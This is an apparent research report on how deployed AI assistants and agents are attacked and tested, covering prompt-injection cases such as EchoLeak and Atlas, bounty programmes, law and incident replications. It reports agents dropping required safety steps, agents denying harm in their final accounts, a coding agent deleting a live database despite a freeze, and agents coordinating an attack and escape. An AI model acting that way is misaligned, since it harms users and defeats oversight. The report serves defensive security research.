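Containment is most developed in coding agents. Anthropic added sandboxing to Claude Code in 2025, and it publishes a ready-made container with a firewall that allows connections only to listed domains. *Agentic AI and Security* argues that this container relies too heavily on its isolation, since it turns off Claude Code's permission prompts by default. If a project inside the container includes a password and the agent can reach an untrusted site, the agent can still leak the password.

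Public examples of a commercial assistant with CaMeL's full design are hard to find. Google has released the code as research software, and Meta's worked examples of the Rule of Two are hypothetical. A vendor has reason to hesitate over adopting such a design if its assistant would then complete half as many tasks as a competitor's.

### Does a good design make testing unnecessary?

Even if software enforces the limits whatever the model does, a company still needs people to attack the live product, because a proof or guarantee covers only the system its designers described. CaMeL treats the output of some tools as trusted, and someone has to choose which. An administrator could reasonably mark the sales assistant's customer records as trusted, because only employees edit them. But the records also contain old emails from customers. The interpreter would then enforce the policy correctly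 but treat text from outsiders as if the company had written it.

Components can also interpret the same rule differently. In Agentforce, two parts read the same address differently, which let data get past the list of trusted addresses. Each part may look correct to someone who reviews it alone, and the mismatch appears only when a tester sends an odd address through the whole product.

Some protections are only instructions that the agent can drop. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks with a required safety step, such as scanning a file for sensitive data before uploading it, and made some of the tools fail. They planted no instructions. An attacker could cause such a failure by using up a scanning service's shared quota.

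The agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the fault hit the safety step, compared with 9 of 247 when faults occurred at random. In 39 of those 50 cases, the agent still finished the user's task, so anyone who checked only the result would have seen a success.

Ma and colleagues then moved the requirement out of the agent's instructions and into software that checks it immediately before the upload or other sensitive action. They recorded no lost protections in 576 runs with this check, and 97 in the runs without it. But a company would not know it needed the change until someone had broken the scanner and watched what the agent did.

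OpenAI similarly advises its business customers to plant harmful instructions in otherwise useful material, follow the agent's actions through to the affected system, and confirm that the limit holds there. It also advises them to test authorisation decisions against the results they expect.

A strong design makes this testing easier because testers can assume the model will obey a hostile sentence, rather than making hundreds of attempts to find out whether it will. They can supply the worst tool calls themselves, as JAW did with GitHub workflows. For the sales assistant, they would request a competitor's record and send it to an outside address. If either call goes through, the policy is wrong, even if the model would rarely have made that call.

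## How is a live product tested, and who is allowed to test it?

To find out whether an AI product's limits hold, testers have to attack the version customers use, with its usual settings and connected tools. The maker can do this at any time, but outside testers have to send hostile text to another company's computers, so they need permission as well as a sound method.

### A test from start to finish

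Suppose an independent researcher wants to test the sales assistant. Attacking a company that uses it would put real customers at risk, so the researcher buys a subscription and sets up an invented company, with its own contact form and customer records.

Testing starts with listing what the assistant reads and where data can leave it. Some routes are easy to miss. In one of Harang's cases, an attacker silently shared a Google document with the victim, whose assistant then used it to answer questions. In another, a filter blocked any mention of a secret project. The chatbot found nothing under a half-guessed name but refused to discuss the correct one, which confirmed the name.

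Next, the researcher chooses what kind of attacker to assume and writes down what that attacker can do. A realistic attacker here is a stranger who can submit the form and receive email but cannot log in. An attack that also needs an administrator's password would worry the company much less.

The researcher then gives one invented customer an unusual price, say $4,317.29, and tries to make the assistant send it out. If the number appears in the log of the researcher's own web server, the attack worked and no real customer lost anything. OpenAI similarly requires people who test its products for rewards to own the accounts they use as victims and not to put real accounts at risk, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

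The server log is better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) recreated reported agent failures in simulation and compared each agent's final message with what had happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49.

The test also needs a control, which is the same enquiry with harmless text of equal length in place of the attack. If the assistant still leaks the price, it has a fault that the planted instruction did not cause.

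Because outputs vary, the researcher repeats both versions many times. OpenAI rewards a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time, and five attempts are too few to establish that. An attack with a true success rate of 40% will succeed in at least three of five attempts about 32% of the time. Even ten successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 30% to 70%.

The report to the vendor gives the steps, settings and dates, along with the number of failed and successful attempts. After the fix, the researcher repeats the attack, tries variations and other ways to get data out, and checks that the assistant still handles ordinary enquiries. Retesting matters even more when an AI system wrote the fix. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* describes a test by researchers at 1Password, a password manager company, in which 49.3% of AI-written patches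 left at least one way to exploit the flaw. The researcher publishes the findings after a fix or an agreed delay.

### Why a second tester may get a different result

Someone who repeats a published attack a month later may be testing a different product. A vendor can change the model, system prompt or filters without telling anyone, and outsiders usually cannot test the old version. If the attack now fails, the vendor may have fixed the flaw, or an unrelated update may have changed how the model responds to that wording. Rewording the attack can help distinguish between these explanations.

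Hidden components make attacks and failures hard to reproduce even when the product hasn't changed. Aim's researchers never learned how Copilot's search worked, so anyone trying to reproduce EchoLeak has to guess at it. Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely include the model's version, its system prompt or what the agent had read before it went wrong.

A vendor that tries to confirm a report can also miss a working attack by chance. If an attack works one time in five, three attempts will all fail about half the time. Even 15 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 20%, and 30 in a row with a rate of up to about 11%.

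### Rebuilding reported incidents

ROGUE-AI, published by Wang and colleagues in November 2026, addresses some of these problems by treating an incident report as a claim about what caused the harm. AI agents build two simulated copies of the situation that differ only in the feature described in the report as the cause. The researchers then run current models in both copies and compare how often harm occurs.

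In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had ordered a freeze on changes. The reported cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. In one simulated copy of this setup, running the software's tests wipes 1,206 live records, while in a control copy the tests use a temporary database. Agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the reported cause.

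The project produced 108 such replications from 96 incidents. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The paper's headline claim is that it reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, counting any with at least one harmful session. But in the main runs, at least one current model caused harm in only 57 of the 108, or 53%. The researchers reproduced the harm in 39 more by using older or weaker models, allowing more steps or restoring missing product details.

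The ForcedLeak replication worked only after such changes. The EchoLeak replication never worked, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled its planted request an attack. This suggests that some newer models recognise the published version of the attack. It does not cast doubt on Aim's demonstration, because Copilot was a different system in January 2025.

#### Attacks and accidents

The attacks that researchers demonstrate differ greatly from the harm that people report. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside research. Sixty-two of those 72 incidents had no attacker. Reporting probably exaggerates the difference, because a company notices a deleted database much sooner than a copied price list.

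The simulation results were more mixed. Sessions without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection for all five models, though only narrowly for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (29% versus 28%). When the comparison includes other attacks, such as malicious tools and packages, attackers caused more harm than accidents for three of the five.

ROGUE-AI can also isolate one decision within a larger incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation coordinated on a message board that one of them had opened, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues tested only the coordination. They ran 70 agents and left half of them without a key they needed. When a line in the configuration listed a message board, 11 of those 35 asked for their key there. When the same line listed a read-only mirror, none of the 70 posted. An offline test could not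 reproduce the escape that followed in the real incident, because it depended on flaws in OpenAI's own systems.

#### Using the replications to test a fix

A vendor can rerun the whole set on a new model for $0.54 to $47. The same method can test a fix. In one replication, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the software tied approval to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it tied approval to a digital fingerprint of the description and checked the fingerprint at every call.

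The harm rates are not reliable estimates for real products. The researchers ran Codex and Claude Code through ten of the replications, and each caused harm in three of 30 sessions, all in the same replication. AI models did most of the work of building and checking the replications. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the original replications, only six of its versions matched the originals on whether the harm recurred.

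### What makers, outsiders and governments can see

A product's maker can see more of how it works than anyone else can. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. A language model writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent against it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses these to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before its final attempt. OpenAI trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, so it learns from its own successes and failures.

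In one attack it found, an email hijacked the agent when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and released it to all Atlas users in December 2025.

Outsiders cannot copy this method because OpenAI does not show them the agent's full reasoning. The company also gave no success rates from before or after the update, so customers cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. It says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

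An automated attacker may miss harms that its simulator does not score. Soon after Atlas came out in October 2025, a user demonstrated that a button on a web page could make the agent replace the contents of the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which the user might later paste (Fortune, 2025). A simulator that scored only the agent's visit to the page could count the attack as safe.

Independent researchers can choose any target and study how several companies' products interact, but they see only what a customer sees. Bug bounty hunters have the same limited view, and they also have an incentive to look only for the flaws that the product's maker pays for.

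Government evaluators can have more access than the public, and they have no product to sell. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that combined ordinary software flaws with a hijack of the agent. OpenAI reported that the attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using, and that the company fixed the problem within one business day. Such evaluators usually depend on the maker's cooperation and cannot test every office assistant on the market.

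None of these groups normally tests a particular company's installation, so customers have to find out for themselves whether their files have the wrong permissions.

### Which flaws earn a reward

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty programme for AI-specific flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for reports of planted text that hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those that produce dangerous biological information.

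OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least half the time helps its staff confirm reports, but it excludes less reliable attacks that would still be useful to an attacker. An attack that works 5% of the time would not qualify for a reward, though someone who emailed it to 1,000 assistants could expect 50 victims.

The journalist Quinn gives the programme's top reward as $7,500, compared with $100,000 for conventional security flaws. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its highest reward to nearly $172,000 and announced a round of security testing with outside researchers. The new maximum is for exceptional critical flaws, so an ordinary prompt injection probably earns far less.

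Google's AI bug bounty, opened in October 2025, pays according to the effect on the victim. SecurityWeek reports up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives as qualifying examples a prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

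Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains why the company's earlier programme excluded jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, and staff struggle to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw, which matters when only the first person to report it gets paid.

Anthropic, by contrast, offered up to $15,000 in 2024 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden subjects. It also paid Fendley's team a bounty for their work on GitHub workflows. Microsoft has rewarded reports of AI flaws since October 2023, when it opened a bounty for Bing's chatbot. Its subsidiary GitHub gave a reward for Guan's attack on Copilot.

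Rewards also attract worthless reports. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software because most of the growing number of automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). This did not close Google's AI bounty, but similar submissions could make prompt injections harder to report anywhere, because a reviewer who tries a real attack once and sees it fail may take it for another invented flaw.

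### Does prompt injection deserve a CVE?

EchoLeak received a CVE identifier, but PromptArmor's attack on Atlassian's Rovo did not. CVEs were designed mainly for software that customers install, and they help a customer find out which version to replace. When a hosted assistant has a flaw, the vendor fixes it and the customer has nothing to do. Microsoft still issues CVEs for serious flaws in its cloud services, because customers may want to know what they were exposed to.

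A flaw in an AI product should get a CVE number if someone can name the product, the access an attacker needs and the change that stops the attack. EchoLeak meets that test because it was a specific path through one product, and Microsoft could close it. Rovo's unchecked tool for opening web pages also meets it. A finding that a model obeys planted text in 3% of attempts does not, because that general tendency is not a bug in one version and no patch removes it. Giving every successful wording its own number would also fill the public list with near-duplicates.

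OpenAI (2025) issues CVEs for technical flaws in its products that could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its policy covers only flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, which seems to exclude those found by its own automated attacker. Customers therefore cannot use CVE counts to compare vendors, because a company that tests thoroughly and fixes its flaws without publishing them may have as few CVEs as a company that does no testing.

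### What the law permits

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows victims to sue. It can apply even to researchers who attack their own test accounts, because they are still using the vendor's servers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that people who are allowed to access information do not exceed their authorisation merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Breaking a product's terms of service is therefore weaker grounds for prosecution than it used to be, but a researcher whose attack opens another customer's records still faces serious legal risk.

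In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. The policy guides only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue, a state can still apply its own law, and a vendor can still close the researcher's account.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening account bans. In a longer paper that year, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend their accounts. Their 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, added a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to alert other developers whose models may have the same flaws.

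In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne turned some of these ideas into a standard promise for companies to adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), these companies promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not take legal action against it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. HackerOne sells bounty services, so it gains when more companies invite testing.

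| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Federal charges for good-faith security research | Lawsuits, state and foreign law, account bans |
| HackerOne's AI promise | Legal action and some terms of service, at companies that adopt it | Systems the company does not own or control |

The second gap matters for products built from several companies' parts. The sales assistant's vendor could adopt the promise, but it might rent its model from one company and keep customer records with another. A test that affects all three companies' systems needs permission from all three. According to HackerOne's documentation, adopting the promise also doesn't add to the list of products a company lets people test. New programmes on the platform receive HackerOne's older promise for conventional security research by default, but a company has to choose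 to adopt the AI promise.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties on manufacturers but gives researchers no such protection. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that someone is actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

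A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated does not trigger this duty, so the Act would not have required a report of EchoLeak on the evidence Microsoft gave. The Act clearly covers a coding agent that customers install, but it generally does not cover a service that runs entirely on the vendor's servers unless the service processes data that an installed product needs to work. The reports go to the authorities, so they may not produce the public count of real attacks that is still missing.

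### Does publication help attackers?

Attempts to attack LiteLLM soon after disclosure suggest that attackers read security research. But keeping a flaw private can leave it unfixed. Cline did not act on Khan's private report and removed the faulty workflow only after he published his findings.

Publishing a flaw after it is fixed usually exposes few customers of a hosted assistant, because the vendor has already updated the product for everyone. It may still teach attackers a trick that works on a rival product. Deciding whether to publish is harder when the flaw is still open, as Rovo's was when PromptArmor published it. Customers could then keep outside documents away from Rovo, but attackers learned of the flaw at the same time.

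Researchers can reduce that risk by describing the mechanism without publishing the exact text. Customers can still see which feature to turn off, but other researchers will find the claim harder to check. The discoverer should therefore give the full text privately to the vendor and, if possible, to an independent tester.

### Do security firms exaggerate?

Alarming findings help security firms sell protection. In *Inside the AI security conclave*, Van hamme reports that researchers at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, agreed language models would always be vulnerable to determined attackers. He reasonably concludes that people should study whole systems, not just a model's inputs and outputs. He then recommends the monitoring product from Blue41, the company he co-founded, and invites readers to book an introduction.

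His commercial interest is a reason to doubt his account of how well the seminar received Blue41's approach. It does not make the conclusion wrong, and NVIDIA's team reached a similar one from its own testing. Commercial interest can also affect which problems firms study. Prompt injection dominates the demonstrations in Wang and colleagues' collection but hardly appears among the reported losses, and a firm that sells injection filters has little reason to investigate an agent that deletes the wrong database.

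Makers decide which reports count as flaws, and they have an incentive to play down what outsiders find, as when Google called the calendar attacks on Gemini "theoretical". An outside demonstration is useful because both the maker and the researchers can check it.

The details of real incidents are less dependable, whoever reports them. Wang and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed sources available and had to correct 76 of them, usually by changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records directly contradicted their sources. In one, a headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television programme to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error.

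## Is this research needed whatever one thinks of the wider field?

A company that rejects everything written about AI safety still needs to know whether a stranger's email can make its AI assistant leak a contract. This is true whether one thinks AI is overhyped, fears a catastrophe, or doubts, as many security specialists do, that academic work on attacking models has achieved much. Von Hippel and Miyazono, in *Research Report*, separate AI security from AI ethics, which studies social harms, and from AI safety, which they describe as the study of growing AI capabilities and the risk these pose to human survival.

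The argument for studying deployed systems has four premises:

1. Companies already use products that connect language models to private data and tools.
2. This connection gives outsiders a way to cause harm.
3. Some flaws appear only in the assembled product.
4. Finding a flaw lets someone reduce the harm, by repairing the product, restricting it or turning it off.

If these are true, and the harm is worth the cost of preventing, somebody should look for flaws in assembled products.

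### The evidence for each premise

**Companies use these products.** The lowest recent estimate, from the Census Bureau, is that about a fifth of American businesses use AI. There is less evidence on how many of their systems can take actions. Von Hippel and Miyazono asked Maitai, which routes its customers' requests to language models, to analyse its traffic, and Maitai found that 32.7% of the requests involved tool calls. Maitai is a single vendor, so the share elsewhere could be very different.

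**Outsiders can cause harm through deployed AI systems.** EchoLeak and the attacks on Agentforce are enough to establish this, because the premise requires only that such attacks be possible, not common. Lucas points out that serious harm used to be unlikely because consumers rarely used raw models directly. It became more likely when developers built models into polished products.

**Some flaws appear only in the assembled product.** The most direct evidence predates today's assistants. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues used full access to attack deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. The flaws often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model might let an invalid input through to another that could not handle it properly. Making each model more accurate would not have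 fixed this. SalesBleed exploited a similar mismatch between two components of Agentforce.

**Finding a flaw lets someone reduce the harm.** This premise has the weakest support. Microsoft closed the path that EchoLeak used, and nobody knows of a victim. But Cline ignored a private warning, and vendors' fixes have often left a model just as likely to follow the next planted instruction. The evidence is also limited to individual cases, because nobody can count the thefts that a repair prevented. The argument requires only that finding a flaw gives people a new chance to reduce the harm, even if they don't take it.

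### Why the argument needs no forecast

The argument for this research doesn't depend on a particular forecast of AI progress. If progress stopped tomorrow, the sales assistant would still read messages from strangers and look up customer records, with the same flaws as today. If progress sped up, companies would probably give their agents more access, and outsiders would have more to gain from attacking them.

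A breakthrough that made models ignore every planted instruction would remove one large class of attacks, but it would not have stopped the Drift thieves or the forged click in Claude for Chrome. If companies grew disappointed with AI and abandoned it within five years, their data would still be exposed until then.

The premises of this research don't depend on a view of AI safety, because the attacker can be an ordinary thief and the model need not have aims of its own. They also don't require a theory of why models make mistakes, a central question in adversarial machine learning. A tester can show that a customer's price reached an outside server without explaining what happened inside the model.

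### The case against adversarial machine learning

Some of the harshest criticism of the academic field comes from its own members. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out their criticism in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, having first made the case in February 2025. They work at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, and one of them, Nicholas Carlini, has spent years breaking other researchers' defences, including the 12 in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

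The argument starts from an older problem with images. An attacker takes a photograph x with the correct label y and looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier's error, L(x + δ, y), as large as possible. The size of the change is limited. For instance, each pixel may move by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The attacker can calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and follow it towards a strong attack. Success is easy to check because the classifier's label is either right or wrong. Researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade without solving it.

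Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Comparing the image problem with a jailbreak and with an attack on the sales assistant shows how far this applies to product testing.

| | Image classifier | Jailbreak | Planted instruction in the sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | The label is wrong | A judge considers the answer harmful | A marked price leaves the company |
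| What the attacker may change | Each pixel, by a small amount | Any text, and sometimes the model itself | Any text the form accepts |
| How to find strong attacks | Follow the gradient | Mostly human ingenuity | Mostly human ingenuity, often without seeing the steps in between |
| Whether others can repeat the test | Yes, on a published model | Often only until the vendor updates the model | Often only until the vendor updates the product |

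Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer, and it is unclear which attacks should count. For example, a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence has produced harmful output but discovered nothing. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model, which would have been a pointless test for an image classifier because anyone who can retrain a classifier can ruin it.

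The problem is harder to solve with text than with images. An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel, so gradients are a poor guide to better wording. Automated methods often produce gibberish, and skilled people still find stronger attacks. When the rules limited how much each pixel could change, researchers could sometimes prove that no permitted change would fool a classifier. They can't prove this without a limit on the attacker.

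Attacks on AI systems and defences against them are hard to evaluate. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing attacks that the judge also misses. Researchers also have to check that a defence leaves the model useful, which depends on what each user wants. Unannounced updates to the model make the results hard to repeat.

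Rando and colleagues list seven such difficulties and find that six apply to prompt injection. The exception concerns training data, which matters more in privacy research. But they acknowledge that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as sending an unauthorised email, and that a tester can measure success directly. Research on deployed products therefore avoids much of the difficulty of defining success, though its results are still hard to repeat.

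#### The opposing views they consider

One opposing view is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy examples to real security. Rando and colleagues accept that this may explain the change, but they worry that a field that failed on the simple problems has little hope of solving the complicated ones.

Another argument is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. One reply is that a user can split a forbidden question into harmless ones. Methods that look for warning signs inside the model also failed when researchers used them to detect altered images.

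Some companies settle for layers of filters that make failure less likely. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and secret. This criticism supports giving testers more access to products. It applies less to open designs such as CaMeL, whose limits anyone can inspect and which do not rely on the model to resist an attack.

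The last view is that newer models are already harder to attack. Security researchers reply that models now resist attacks better on average, but the worst case has barely changed. The public competition described earlier partly supports this reply, because even the most resistant model failed at least once.

#### Two reasons to do research

Rando and colleagues recognise two good reasons for research in the field, and ask researchers to state which one they have. The first is to study real security vulnerabilities, where an attack on a poorly defined problem can be valuable if the potential harm is clear and immediate. The second is to advance scientific understanding, which they think requires narrow, formal problems on which people can measure progress.

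EchoLeak had the first purpose. Aim's researchers showed that an outsider could take data from a particular product, Copilot, and its maker then changed the product. They did not measure how robust language models are in general, and their work would be poor evidence on that question. Someone can therefore accept everything Rando and colleagues write about the lack of scientific progress and still want people to test Copilot.

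### Attacks that nobody would bother to use

An earlier criticism is that academics studied attackers who do not exist. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product whose attackers would need to change an image without people noticing, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, because viewers who want to watch the fight don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch.

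Their best-known example is a stop sign. Researchers had shown that carefully designed stickers could make a model misread one, and often mentioned self-driving cars to explain why this mattered. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. A car that is safe on real roads already has to cope with missing signs.

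Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no attacks using gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. A security company also gave them data from its deployed phishing detector, which could not confidently classify 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found decades-old tricks.

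They also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured the attacker's own time. Most counted queries, the number of times an attacker has to consult the model. Query counts can mislead, as a phishing contest showed. The winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 but submitted first, so an attacker in a hurry might prefer its approach.

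This criticism has good replies. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the ones that help. If so, researchers can use a gradient attack as a faster substitute for the real one. Practitioners' lack of interest is also weak evidence that a risk is small. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of 28 organisations, most practitioners had not yet come to terms with the subject. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves said they could not yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

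#### From possible attacks to actual risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) extend the criticism to language models. They work at Cisco, which sells security products, and their main subject is criminals who use models as tools. They explain that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. Tests of what a model can do address only the hazard and part of the frequency.

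Lukošiūtė and Swanda illustrate the gap with phishing. Studies had shown that models write persuasive phishing emails, but the FBI received no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell sharply after a provider of free web domains shut down. This suggests that criminals were short of domains rather than well-written emails, although Lukošiūtė and Swanda say that slow adoption of the models may also be an explanation. Their figures stop in 2024, so they don't cover how criminals use current models.

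Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three leading models of 2024 with 100 requests for help with typical steps in an attack. The models agreed to at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The two researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up known techniques without enabling new ones or letting complete beginners carry out an attack. More capable models could change that rating, but judging the risk would still require evidence about attackers as well as models.

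Research on deployed AI is open to the same criticism, because prompt injection rarely appears in reports of real harm. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) describes a category of attacks that academics had carried out on real production systems, though it was unclear who else would want to carry them out. Some published prompt injections would fit this category, such as those that make an assistant read abusive text aloud.

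EchoLeak would not, because plenty of people would like to read a company's confidential files. It also does better than the stickers on the stop-sign test. The attacker can write any email that looks like normal business, needs no gradients, and can send it for almost nothing. The attack is realistic, but someone still had to spend weeks or months finding a way past Microsoft's defences, and a thief might choose a deceptive phone call instead because it may take less work.

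### Four people with different views of AI

#### Someone who thinks AI is overhyped

A sceptic can easily accept the argument, because a product does not have to work well to leak data. Woźniak, in *AI will compromise your cybersecurity posture*, dismisses several alarming claims about AI. One widely reported result, that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of known flaws, was based on only 15 flaws. He thinks the real danger is that companies rush to connect their data to complex systems they do not understand.

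One of the cases Woźniak collects from other people's findings concerns audit logs, which record who opened which file. A user found that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes opened a file without leaving an entry in the log, and that it would also do so when asked. A dishonest employee could have used this to read files without being logged. According to Woźniak, Microsoft fixed the problem without telling its customers, who therefore had no reason to doubt their old logs. This kind of flaw can occur even if AI is not powerful.

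#### Someone who doubts adversarial machine learning

The academic critics often recommend research on deployed systems as the remedy. Evtimov and colleagues agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that the most commonly studied attacks were not a significant concern for real products, and concluded that researchers should study whole systems, where cruder attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise want researchers to describe the attacker's aims against the complete system and to account for what an attack costs.

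A doubter can reasonably demand that researchers say, for each attack they demonstrate, who the attacker is, what access the attack needs, how much work it took, and whether an easier attack would achieve the same thing.

#### Someone chiefly worried about catastrophic risk

A person with this worry may consider a leaking sales assistant a minor problem, and the argument gives no reason to rank it higher. They may also want the best security researchers to work on more dangerous systems. That is an objection to the number of people studying office products, and it doesn't contradict any of the four premises.

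Some of this work protects both against strangers who hijack an agent and against agents that go wrong by themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. For example, an access key that opens only one record limits the damage in either case. The two problems overlap only partly, because a more capable system might try to get around its limits over many weeks, which a hijacked office assistant does not do.

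A harder objection is that safer products sell better, and the income pays for more powerful models. If so, security research could add slightly to the danger this person fears. But leaving customers' mail open to thieves would be a cruel and unreliable way to slow the industry, and people can argue for a slower pace more directly.

#### Someone who wants faster adoption

Supporters of AI have reason to want flaws found early, while they are still cheap to fix and before a public breach scares customers away. Uncertainty about security can also hold back adoption. In an anecdotal survey of five startup founders by von Hippel and Miyazono, four had security concerns. All five used AI to write software, but none let it change live systems on its own.

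Other companies are less careful. A founder outside the survey described a system in which a model rewrites code whenever the software reports an error. The new code goes live automatically if it passes a single test on the input that caused the error. An attacker who can trigger errors might be able to influence what the model writes, so the founder would benefit from having someone test whether this attack works.

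This supporter may still oppose compulsory testing before every release, because it takes time and money. The argument does not require such testing, since independent researchers can test a product already on sale without delaying anybody.

### Does finding flaws one at a time build any science?

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) criticise academics for competing to break proprietary models. They want researchers to use open models and shared benchmarks, and to measure one kind of harm at a time. By this standard, an attack on one version of Copilot looks like a poor contribution, because the version soon disappears and the next team cannot build on the work.

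They also describe what an attack can and cannot prove. Let d* be the worst change in a model's output that any permitted attack could cause. If an actual attack causes a change of d₁, then d* is at least d₁. A mathematical proof about the model may show that d* is at most d₂, which gives

d₁ ≤ d* ≤ d₂.

Published attacks can show that a system is insecure, but even a hundred of them can't show that it is safe, because the next attack might be worse.

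The objection holds for single findings. Other people learn very little from a report that an assistant once obeyed a planted sentence, if it gives no success rate or explanation. Collections of findings are more useful. Willison derived his three conditions for data theft by noticing what many flaws had in common, and a developer can apply those conditions to a product that nobody has attacked yet. Others can also run Wang and colleagues' simulated incidents on new models.

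Researchers on deployed systems can also work on the right side of the inequality. If ordinary software ensures that the sales assistant's key opens only one record, a hijacked model can read only that record with the key, whatever the attacker writes, and testers can test that specific limit.

A finding can protect someone even if it adds nothing to science. A building inspector who finds a loose balcony has not advanced engineering, but the people living below are safer once the owner repairs it.

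### Should the effort go into root causes?

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field rewards people for attacking systems. He sorted by hand the studies cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 in papers from security conferences and journals, and 1.12 to 1 in those from AI venues.

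Zhang attributes this to the different standards that the two kinds of paper face. A researcher presenting an attack has to break one system once, while one presenting a defence has to show that it survives many attacks, including ones designed against it, without making the system slow or useless. Even then, another researcher may break it a year later. A university team can also demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, but a good defence may require changes that only the product's maker can make.

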